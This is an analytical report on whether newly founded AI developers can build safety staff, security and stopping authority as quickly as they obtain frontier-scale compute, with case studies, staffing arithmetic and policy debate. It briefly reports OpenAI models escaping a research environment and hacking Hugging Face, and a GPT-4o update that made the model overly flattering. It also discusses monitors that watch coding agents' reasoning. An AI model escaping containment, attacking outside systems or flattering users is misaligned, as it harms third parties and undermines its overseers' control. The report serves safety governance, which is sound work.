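# Whether New Organisations Can Responsibly Take On Frontier-Scale Computing Power

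## New AI developers and frontier-scale compute

A frontier AI model is among the most capable general-purpose models in existence. Training one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working together, and until recently only a handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, could get that many. Chip makers, cloud companies and sovereign wealth funds now help finance data centres for developers that are only a few years or months old. Besides getting the chips, these developers must build the staff, security and decision-making that frontier training demands, and do so in time. Investors, cloud suppliers about to sign a contract, officials reviewing a licence application and engineers with a job offer often have to judge whether a developer can do this.

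Frontier-scale compute means enough computing power to train a model comparable to the strongest existing ones. In late 2026, that means AI chips that need hundreds of megawatts to gigawatts of electric power. The amount required keeps rising, and so does spending. According to *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's costs for computing power and related infrastructure were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A new organisation here means a developer founded, or rebuilt by new leaders, within about three years of gaining frontier-scale compute.

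Safety capacity is the people, security, procedures and authority that an organisation needs to find and act on the risks of its own models. The capacity lag is the time between when an organisation has compute ready for use and when it has the safety capacity that using that compute requires.

Here, "responsibly" means only that a developer can find serious risks in its own model, keep the model secure, and stop development if necessary. A company may have one of these abilities and lack the others. Skilled testers achieve little if the founder overrules them. Without anyone on staff who can run the tests, even a founder willing to halt a training run would not know when to do so. Stopping is also too late if someone has already stolen a copy of the model.

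### How developers make a frontier model

The work starts with pre-training, in which the chips process large amounts of text, code and images and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Internal deployment usually comes next, often before any public release. Staff use the model and may have it write code or run experiments for its successor. The developer then releases the model either as a service, with the weights on servers it controls, or as a download that nobody can recall.

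Developers need to do safety work at every stage of building a model. Before the training run starts, the developer has to secure the cluster, because anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. It also needs a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. During training, it can run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether saved copies of the unfinished model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It should repeat these evaluations before internal deployment and again before release, since reinforcement learning can add abilities that the pre-trained model lacked. After release, someone has to monitor for misuse.

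All this can happen quickly. Poolside, a coding-model company, took one model from the start of training to launch in under nine weeks, according to its *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026). That model has 118 billion parameters, or weights, far fewer than the 2.8 trillion of the largest model it was compared with, so nine weeks is no guide to how long a frontier run would take, but it does show how fast a young company may work. Internal deployment can also begin almost at once. In December 2026, the computer scientist Dean wrote in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that his three-month-old company, Discovery Loop, had already run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, with AI agents working on its models and infrastructure. A developer that waits until release to run its first serious tests will miss this whole period.

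### What a gigawatt can compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of a training run's size. Lawmakers have written some of their thresholds in the same unit, 10^26 FLOP being a common one. Suppose that a site has 1 gigawatt for its computers, that each chip accounts for 2 kilowatts (including its share of servers and networking), that a chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and that training achieves 40% of that peak:

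- 1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 500,000 chips
- 500,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5 × 10^20 FLOP per second
- 10^26 ÷ (5 × 10^20) = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days

The figure of 2 kilowatts per chip fits large sites already running. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026), citing Epoch AI, reports 670,000 chips on 1.29 gigawatts at SpaceXAI's Colossus campus in Memphis, or 1.9 kilowatts each. The newest hardware needs more power per chip. A Japanese consortium plans to run 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips on 140 megawatts, or about 5 kilowatts each, according to *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (James, 2026). At that rate, a gigawatt would support only about 200,000 chips.

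Each newer chip does more work, though, so a better check counts computing power in equivalents of an older chip, Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that Meta's Louisiana site will have the equivalent of 5.24 million H100s on 2,064 megawatts in late 2029. That is about 2.5 million per gigawatt, twice what the worked example assumes, and would cut the 2.3 days to a little over one.

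The time could also be longer, because developers sometimes quote the power of a whole facility, including cooling. At Helios, a campus in West Texas, 200 megawatts of gross power leave 133 for computing, according to Power Online's *Galaxy Completes Phase I Of Its Helios Data Center Campus*. If the gigawatt in the example is gross power, the answer becomes 3.5 days. The 40% is also an assumption, and a team new to running so many chips together may achieve less. At 20%, the time doubles to seven days. The answer therefore lies between a day and a week.

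Over ninety days, the site in the example would perform about 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly forty times 10^26. A far smaller site can also reach 10^26 FLOP. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, plans to add about 27,000 Nvidia chips on up to 84 megawatts, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). On the example's assumptions about speed and use, those chips would take about 43 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A developer building in phases could therefore train a model with that much compute long before its full site is ready, so the deadline for its safety work should fall before the campus is complete.

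### Four entrants and their plans

The four companies below differ a good deal in what they have actually secured.

| Company | Founded | Staff | Latest known funding | Compute | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Early 2025 | About 120 (March 2026) | Nvidia stake of undisclosed size (March 2026) | At least 1 GW of Nvidia systems, agreed | Early 2027 |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | 43 (December 2026) | $1.2 billion seed round (December 2026) | No contract announced with the round | – |
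| Luma AI | 2021 | – | $900 million (2025) | 2 GW planned with Humain | Early 2026, finishing in 2028 or 2029; progress unclear |
| Poolside | Early 2023 | At least 109 (August 2026) | $1 billion from Nvidia (August 2026) | 2 GW planned; main contract ended | Missed the deadline for its first chips |

Thinking Machines Lab, led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, has the firmest agreement. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation at the time, to train frontier models and serve customers (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). It targeted early 2027 for deployment. Only the largest laboratories had then approached a gigawatt, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*, and the company had grown from about 30 employees to 120 in a year.

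The target looked realistic in the summer. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive said Vera Rubin production was on track, though he did not address rumours that a later rack design had slipped from 2027 to 2028. The target is for deployment, so it does not specify when the whole gigawatt will be running. The company has not waited for that capacity to train large models. Poolside's July comparison lists its model Inkling at 975 billion parameters.

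Luma AI, which makes models that generate images and video, is older than the definition of a new organisation strictly allows, but it planned a similar leap. In late 2025, Clark described the plan in *Import AI 436*, an issue of his AI research newsletter. It combined a $900 million funding round with a 2-gigawatt cluster in Saudi Arabia called Project Halo, to be built with Humain. Luma was to start deploying compute in the first quarter of 2026. The partnership was still in place in September, when Luma's chief executive called it vital, according to *Luma AI CEO says Humain pact vital for next era* (Jambi, 2026).

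It is harder to tell whether any of Halo is running. Humain was looking for outside capital that same month, and Hancock (2026) warned in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that it might struggle to sequence its projects and secure customers. Humain's October expansion included 50 megawatts for a US customer that The National could not name in *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Luma, an American company, might be that customer, but it would then have only one-fortieth of the capacity it announced.

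In October 2025, Poolside agreed with CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, to develop a 2-gigawatt campus in Texas called Horizon. CoreWeave would initially take 250 megawatts on a 15-year lease, according to *Poolside Pursues New Partners for Texas Data Center Following CoreWeave Deal Breakdown* (Young, 2026). People familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that Poolside could not bring the first cluster online by CoreWeave's deadline, and that the two companies then ended the contract (*Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*). CoreWeave said that both companies had chosen different paths. A $2 billion funding round also stalled, and potential investors doubted that Poolside could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The investors had commercial reasons for judging Poolside's technical ability, but an outside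 judge of safety would also consider it.

Poolside split its infrastructure business from its model-building business and continued to release smaller models. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion to license its model-building software, offered jobs to 109 of its staff and invested $1 billion in what remained of the company. Poolside intends to pass the $6 billion on to its investors, so the licence fee will not pay for a new Horizon. The job offers matter more to anyone judging the company, because an assessment of its team made in July could have been useless by September.

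Discovery Loop is the opposite case, with people and money but no announced site. Dean was Google's chief scientist before he co-founded it. Reuters reported the company's $1.2 billion funding round in *AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026), carried by BNN Bloomberg, and the Financial Times also reported it. Dean wrote that the company was running experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". He did not mention a compute contract or a safety team, but this is weak evidence that the company lacks them, because a funding announcement is a poor place to look for either. On the public evidence, Discovery Loop is a candidate for frontier-scale compute but has not been shown to have it.

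These companies have raised little money compared with the price of a gigawatt of computing power. Epoch AI's estimate for Hyperion works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, as does the $48.7 billion that Heffernan gave for Colossus. Both figures come from Epoch AI's modelling, so they do not confirm each other. At that price, Discovery Loop's whole seed round would buy about 32 megawatts, and Luma's $900 million would cover little more than 1% of Halo. Someone else, such as a chip maker, cloud company, lender or state, has to pay for the rest and can set conditions, including on safety, before the chips arrive.

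Established developers also face delays. OpenAI's flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had only about 200 megawatts of computing power in operation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which also moved the estimate for the site's last two buildings from July to November. An announced start date is best read as the earliest possible one. A developer can use a delay to prepare.

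### Training, owning, hosting and renting out

Headlines about gigawatt-scale data centres tend to name one company, often not the one that will train a model. Galaxy Digital owns the Helios campus, controls its building and power, and leases it to CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists CoreWeave as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Only OpenAI needs to be able to test the resulting model for dangerous capabilities and decide whether training continues. CoreWeave needs good security because OpenAI's weights will be on its machines, and it could in principle cut off a customer.

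Computing power can pass through more than one company before it reaches a developer. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that Nebius is the first customer for Humain's large campus at Neom. Nebius is itself a cloud company that rents computing power to others. Humain's total megawatts are therefore a poor guide to the safety capacity it needs as a developer, which depends on how much computing power it keeps for training its own models. Poolside planned to be both landlord and developer at its Horizon site, and an assessment of Horizon would have had to treat the two roles separately even before the company split them.

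Renting also makes a new developer harder to detect in advance. Epoch AI can track Hyperion years ahead through satellite images and regulatory filings because the campus has to be built. A company that rents chips in a finished building produces no such evidence. Rental rates for AI chips were falling in December 2026, according to a report by The Information that AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page summarised, and Luma's chief executive called this a "welcome correction" for new laboratories that train their own models. A developer that already has the money could get compute in the time it takes to sign a lease, rather than the years it takes to build a campus.

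## Why safety capacity may grow more slowly than compute

A developer that rents a finished data centre could have frontier-scale compute within weeks. Whether its safety capacity can keep up depends on how much of that capacity money can buy and how much the staff have to build together over time. The argument for expecting a capacity lag has four steps:

1. Money can buy frontier-scale compute within months.
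2. Some safety capacity grows only with time and with experience that staff share.
3. Serious risk begins when a developer starts to use the compute, often well before it releases anything.
4. A new organisation that uses its compute at once will therefore go through a period in which nobody manages some of the risks.

### Buying compute

Money can buy compute quickly, though not always. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in about four months, but Poolside missed the deadline for its first cluster despite a signed contract with CoreWeave.

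A new team may also use its chips less efficiently, which delays its first large model and the risks that come with it. But even at half the usual efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP on a gigawatt site takes only a few days longer.

### What staff have to learn together

The idea that some abilities take time to build comes from research on ordinary companies. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that managers limit how fast a firm can grow. Managers who have worked together know how the company runs and what their colleagues can do. People outside the firm lack this knowledge, and newcomers gain it by working alongside the existing managers, who then have less time to plan the next expansion. This limits how fast the firm grows but not its eventual size, because the newcomers become experienced managers themselves. Penrose relied mostly on reasoning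 and on the histories of particular firms. She published her detailed case study of the Hercules Powder Company, an American explosives and chemicals maker, separately in 1960.

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, extended the idea beyond managers. They compared a company's know-how to the water in a bathtub and its research spending to the flow from the tap. The company can increase the flow instantly, but the level takes time to rise. They also described "time compression diseconomies", meaning that spending at a steady rate for a whole period adds more know-how than spending at twice that rate for half the period.

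The paper is conceptual. It cites two studies from the 1960s, by Scherer and by Mansfield, as evidence of this effect in research, and it cautions that many assets do not show it. Applying the idea to AI therefore requires identifying which parts of safety capacity are affected. A tester's sense of which odd results matter probably is, while hardware for securing a cluster probably is not.

Dierickx and Cool also pointed out that lacking one kind of know-how can make another hard to build. For example, a safety team will struggle to test a model if the company has too few engineers to keep the cluster running. Know-how also decays without upkeep, and an AI company can lose it all at once, as Poolside may have after Nvidia's job offers.

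Published knowledge does not help every company equally. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment the paper cites, students who had learned the programming language Pascal then learned LISP much more effectively than students who were new to programming. A firm's ability also depends on more than the abilities of its individual employees, because someone has to pass the information to colleagues who can understand it, and staff have to know who knows what. A firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to catch up later.

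Cohen and Levinthal's theory draws on broad psychological research, but their own statistical test was narrower. According to a summary in AcaWiki's *Absorptive capacity*, it compared firms' research spending, as a share of sales, with survey measures of technological opportunity. Such a test can show that firms invest in research partly to learn, but not how long a firm without expertise needs to acquire it.

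The best-known theory about young organisations, the "liability of newness", gives the argument the least support. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe introduced it in his 1965 chapter *Social structure and organizations*. He argued that new organisations are more likely to fail because their members must learn new roles and work with strangers, and because outsiders have little reason yet to trust the organisation. These were propositions that other researchers tested only later. *"The liability of newness" revisited* (Yang and Aldrich, 2017) found a mismatch between what he had proposed and what the tests measured. One source of confusion is that his claim also covered new forms of organisation, not only young firms, as Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations* explains.

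Researchers also disagree about how an organisation's risk of failure changes with age. Henderson (1999), in *Firm strategy and age dependence*, listed two alternatives to the liability of newness: a liability of adolescence and a liability of obsolescence. Young firms are also usually small, and Singh and Lumsden (1990) treated smallness as a separate explanation in their review of the field. A new AI developer with billions of dollars is young but not small. Most importantly, these studies measured whether organisations survived, not whether they operated safely, and a laboratory that closes stops training models.

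### Time compression in numbers

Suppose a safety programme costs $20 million when a company builds it over two years, and each halving of the time multiplies the total cost by 2.5.

| Time to build | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 24 months | $20 million |
| 12 months | $50 million |
| 6 months | $125 million |
| 3 months | $312.5 million |

The company in the greatest hurry pays almost 16 times as much. But a gigawatt of computing power costs about $38 billion on Epoch AI's estimates, so even the three-month programme adds less than 1% to the bill. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* presents a formal model of competing firms in which costs rise with speed in this way, because extra effort brings diminishing returns. At a company this rich, rising costs alone do not cause safety capacity to lag behind compute; a lag also requires something that money cannot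 speed up.

The time new staff need to learn on the job may slow the growth of safety capacity. An entry in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* simulates how limits on what a company can absorb affect its growth. As a simpler version for a safety team, suppose a company has 10 safety staff who know its systems and needs 80, and each new hire takes six months to learn the systems. If it hires five people a month, it reaches 80 after 14 months, when 50 of them (63%) know the systems. If it hires ten a month, it reaches 80 after seven months, but only 20 of them (25%) know the systems.

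Those figures are generous, because they assume that everyone starts learning on arrival. Penrose's reasoning implies a tighter limit. If people learn only beside an experienced colleague, who can teach one newcomer at a time, the number who know the systems can at most double every six months. It goes from 10 to 20, then 40, then 80, which takes 18 months however many people the company hires on the first day. In general:

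time needed = L × log₂(N ÷ S)

Here L is the time a newcomer takes to learn, N is the number of experienced staff the company needs, and S is the number it starts with. If the compute is ready after 12 months, the company will then have 40 of the 80 experienced staff it needs and a capacity lag of six months.

The inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If each experienced person can teach two newcomers at once, the number of experienced people triples every six months and passes 80 within a year, so the lag disappears. Starting with 20 people who know the systems also cuts the time to 12 months, and halving the learning time cuts it to nine. An outside judge can ask about all of these inputs, for example how many of the safety staff have worked together before and how long the last few hires took to become useful.

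### When the risk begins

A model can do serious harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer while it added controls (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). These included closer monitoring of models' reasoning during training and tighter limits on their internet access.

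The incident was one of two reasons that Anthropic's chief executive gave for slowing the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers should limit how fast capabilities advance "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His other reason was that AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors. He was, in effect, describing a capacity lag at established laboratories. That makes a lag at a newer laboratory more plausible, but it also means that laboratories do not eliminate the lag simply by getting older.

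Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objects that companies can hold back unsafe products. *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said that if engineers cannot make a self-driving car safe, the answer is "Don't ship it." Huang sells the chips in question, but there is evidence for his view. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of one of its Astra models in the autumn after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But refusing to ship a model does not prevent a thief from copying its weights or the model from escaping during testing. On escapes, Huang said that a laboratory unable to contain its experiments should shut down.

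Even if safety capacity lags behind compute, the risk need not go unmanaged. A developer that is short of safety staff can train smaller models, rent its chips to someone else or leave them idle. If a $38 billion site has a useful life of five years, leaving it idle wastes about $21 million a day, or $3.8 billion over six months. Renting out the chips would recover some of that, so anyone assessing the developer should check whether its contracts allow it.

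Compute also does not make a model dangerous by itself. A newcomer's first models may be far less capable than the strongest ones, and a company that uses its chips to generate video poses different risks from one that trains AI agents to write code. While a company's models remain well behind, its safety capacity can lag without much danger, provided someone there is checking how capable the models have become.

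### Ways to shorten the lag

Most new laboratories hire people from older ones, and these hires already know how to run dangerous-capability evaluations. If a group moves together, its members also know one another's strengths, so they should learn a new system faster.

Other industries also have people with useful experience. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and called for laboratories to run more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, in a passage that Constantin quoted. A new developer can recruit those people, much as countries new to nuclear power hire operators from abroad. These hires meet much of the staffing need for safety and bring good procedures with them. But even a safety chief with 20 years' experience has to learn the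 company's own cluster and training code, and has only as much authority as the founder allows.

Safety frameworks are easy to copy. Amodei (2026) relies on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them, and that laboratories competing for staff copy one another's responsible practices. A newcomer can thus have a list of dangerous capabilities and planned responses on its first day, but it still needs people to run the tests and notice when a threshold written for another company's model does not suit its own. Dierickx and Cool add that even a firm with a valuable ability may not know which of its practices produced it. A published framework may therefore omit the practices that made it work at the original company.

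Outside testers can do some of the work of finding risks. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access like an employee's, rather than only occasional tests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they could stay independent. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that evaluators earning a fifth of an employee's pay would eventually apply to work there. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside the firms they oversee because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who thinks METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check even on Anthropic alone. If that is true, new laboratories may have to wait for testers as they do for chips. Testers also cannot secure a model's weights or halt a training run unless the developer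 or the law gives them that power.

AI could do more than any of these because it can reduce the number of people a developer needs. Dierickx and Cool describe how Canon overcame Xerox's large network of repair staff by designing copiers that needed less servicing. AI agents might similarly read logs, check code for security flaws and run thousands of tests overnight, and a new company can rent the same agents as an old one. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Agents could therefore supply labour for testing, monitoring and security, but somebody has to judge whether they did the work properly, which takes experience that a new team lacks. The same agents also speed up model development, so they shorten the lag only if they help safety work more than capability work.

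Finally, a young firm has no bad habits to undo. Stinchcombe thought that organisations keep the forms they had at their founding, even when people try to change them. A founder who puts a safety team beside the training team from the start may therefore gain a lasting benefit from an arrangement that an older company would struggle to add. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach no longer works. Anthropic built a strong safety reputation while it was young. Early design can cover procedures and authority, and it takes few resources. But the same theory implies that a founder who leaves safety until later will find it hard to add.

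No company can buy a record of having stopped when stopping was against its interests. Dierickx and Cool cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought that anyone paying for trust must already doubt its worth. Because a new developer has no such record to point to, as an older one might, anyone assessing it from outside has to rely on formal powers and contracts.

### Racing and entrenchment

Even if safety capacity is likely to lag behind compute, people disagree about whether requiring new developers to meet safety standards before they train frontier models would make the world safer. One worry is that more entrants would mean more racing, with each developer cutting corners on safety to keep up. The other is that the requirements would protect companies that already meet them from competition.

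Amodei blames commercial incentives for the danger of a race to the bottom. He does not say that having more companies makes it worse, but his plan implies that it could, because frontier companies in democratic countries would have to agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) likewise argues that laboratories can avoid such a race by working together. Each new frontier company adds another party that has to agree. Lawfare quotes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause only if others "at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner". If each developer had an independent 90% chance of joining an agreement, all of them would join 66% of the time with four developers and 43% of the time with eight. Real decisions would not be independent, since a pause by the leaders would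 put pressure on the rest, but agreement among eight would still be harder to verify than among four.

A safety-minded newcomer can add to the race too. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who wants more caution than Amodei does, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence even as it encourages them to compete on safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. He also says a company can pull others towards better practices without leading, though less strongly. Founders who say they must reach the frontier quickly to make it safe should have to explain why second place would not be enough.

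Opponents hold a mix of views. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the leading laboratories' plan a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compares it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission's decision in 1975 to give three credit-rating agencies official status. The commission never published criteria for joining them, and 25 years later there were still only three. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and he predicts long queues of models awaiting approval. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly claims that only rich companies could afford mandatory independent testing.

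Some laboratories want regulation together with an exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that they were asking for "barriers to entry" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). A coordinated pause could count as an illegal restriction of output, although OpenAI's head of policy said that he did not expect to need a waiver. Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic, but he wants the government to enforce rules more aggressively and objects to letting the industry write them.

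In August 2026, before his essay appeared, Amodei replied on X to the charge of regulatory capture. He wrote that Anthropic tries to support rules that burden the leaders more than their challengers, and gave the example of California's SB 53, which he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He prefers a form of pacing that would slow the very best models but not those catching up. He added that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because powerful models need so much compute. Kahn, who agrees with him on this, concedes that large companies find compliance easier but notes that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

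Cost is a poor reason to exempt a company with frontier-scale compute from testing. An investor that can pay $38 billion for a gigawatt can also pay for testing, though a ten-person start-up might not be able to. Gomez's history of the rating agencies raises a more serious problem. Money does not help a newcomer if incumbents control who qualifies or nobody publishes the criteria. A rule can avoid this by setting published criteria and giving the decision to someone the leading laboratories do not choose.

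Exemptions for small companies are harder to design when a months-old developer can have a gigawatt of chips and almost no revenue. A threshold based on revenue alone would exempt the companies whose safety capacity is most likely to lag behind their compute. A threshold based on compute or training costs would cover those companies and still exempt a ten-person start-up with little compute.

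## The staff a frontier developer needs

The number of safety staff a developer needs depends on the jobs to be done, which are much the same whether the company employs 40 people or 5,000.

### Six jobs

One of the six jobs below combines alignment research, which aims to make a model do what its developers intend, with interpretability research, which aims to work out what is happening inside the model.

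| Job | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Nobody knows whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, so the safety framework never takes effect |
| Alignment and interpretability research | The company cannot tell a model that behaves well from one that behaves well only during tests |
| Safeguards and misuse monitoring | Users get whatever dangerous abilities the evaluators found, and nobody notices who is using them |
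| Incident response | Staff see a problem, then lose hours finding out who may switch the model off |
| Information security | A thief can copy the weights and run the model without any safeguards |
| Legal compliance and reporting | The company misses reporting deadlines, and officials learn of an accident from the news |

OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Zico Kolter, who heads the company's safety panel, described its groups in May 2026 while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists a team for guardrails and evaluations, one for the company's safety framework, one for alignment, one that writes the rules for how models should behave, and others that investigate. OpenAI's job advert *Program Manager, Safety* seeks someone to run the safety review and bring together the views of research, product, engineering,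 legal and policy staff. At a company of 40 people, a founder might do this, which would save a salary but give the job to the person with the strongest reason to launch.

A new developer can contract out some of this work. A law firm can handle much of the compliance, and outside testers can run evaluations if they have time. Alignment research is probably the safest position to leave unfilled for the first few months, because the leading laboratories publish much of theirs and a model well behind the frontier is less likely to go wrong in ways nobody has seen. Incident response is the worst position to leave unfilled, because somebody has to act when a problem the other staff missed comes to light.

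### A minimum roster

Three of the jobs cannot keep office hours, because attackers work at night and AI agents run all weekend. Suppose that a company wants someone awake and at a screen at all times:

- A week has 168 hours, so at 40 hours each, one seat takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people.
- After holidays, sickness and training, each person works about 45 weeks a year, so the seat takes 4.2 × 52 ÷ 45 = 4.9 people.

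Three such seats, for an incident commander (the person who takes charge in an emergency), misuse monitoring and security, need about 15 people, not counting anyone who tests models or does research. Putting two more people on each of the six jobs by day, so that one resignation does not leave a job empty, brings the total to 27.

That would be 63% of Discovery Loop's 43 employees and 23% of the 120 at Thinking Machines Lab. It would be 0.5% at Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees at the end of September according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Round-the-clock cover requires nearly the same number of people at any company, so it takes up the largest share of staff at the smallest ones.

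On-call rotas reduce the number of staff needed. Daytime staff take turns being on call overnight, and with six people on a rota, each is on call one week in six. The company could have one person on shift at all times to read every kind of alert, which takes five people, and draw two rotas from its 12 daytime staff, one for incidents and one for security. This would reduce the total from 27 to 17. It would still be difficult, since some alignment researchers and lawyers would have to take shifts for which they have little training.

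An on-call rota slows the response to an alert. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling has 975 billion parameters, which take up about two terabytes at two bytes each. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a model of that size in 26 minutes. A security engineer who needs half an hour to wake up, log in and understand the alert would be too late, unless the system had already cut the connection automatically.

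Automated systems can do much of the monitoring. OpenAI described its system in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel regularly grades leading AI companies' safety practices. One of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models reviews everything its internal coding agents write and do, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may go against a user's intent or break security rules.

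How many staff a monitor saves depends on how often it flags a session. Suppose that agents run 100,000 sessions a day, the monitor flags one in a thousand, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each alert. Checking then takes 25 hours a day, slightly more than keeping one person on duty around the clock would cover. If the monitor flags one session in 10,000, checking takes two and a half hours a day, but the monitor probably misses more problems.

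Staff also have to notice when the monitor doesn't cover the right systems. OpenAI's monitor covered "all standard internal coding agent deployments" and was running before the company's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it may not have covered the research environment the models escaped from. Few founders would let software halt a training run by itself, because idle chips are expensive, so the company needs someone on duty who is authorised to make that decision.

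### What developers disclose

The same survey asked companies to name their technical safety teams, describe what each one does, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported "10+" staff in a safety centre that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two teams, but none of the three gave staff numbers. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not return the survey.

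Z.ai also reported a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster, and at least one live emergency drill in the past year. Ten people could keep two on duty around the clock, but that would leave nobody to build the safeguards. Either the roster is on-call or it uses staff from other parts of the company. Both would be reasonable, but a ticked box does not show which one Z.ai uses or whether it works. The index's reviewers gave the company an F for risk assessment.

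Asked in the survey about emergencies, OpenAI said that it has response leads and on-call rotations across several functions, and that it had used its ability to withdraw a model worldwide when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Anthropic instead pointed to its published policies. A cloud supplier with a contract to offer is better placed than a survey to get a direct answer. It can ask who was on duty at 3 a.m. last Sunday and how long that person would have needed to shut down a model.

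### Counting from outside

The most widely repeated estimate of safety staffing comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who called it rough in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated that about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Mentat objects that the column does not define a safety job, although alignment research, attacking models to find their weak points, policing users and writing policy are different kinds of work. It also notes that the companies differ widely, from about 200 safety staff at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. If the 373 includes those two figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

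Kolter also gave a figure of about 200 safety staff for OpenAI, which deserves the most weight because he oversees them and was testifying in court. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a critical article on a little-known site. On those numbers, safety staff made up 4.4% of the company in the spring and would make up 2.5% if it reached its target without adding more safety staff.

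*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates far lower numbers, with 15 full-time technical safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The author looked for teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from research agendas and publications. When readers questioned the figures for the big companies, the author agreed that they might be underestimates and that many other employees may work on safety some of the time.

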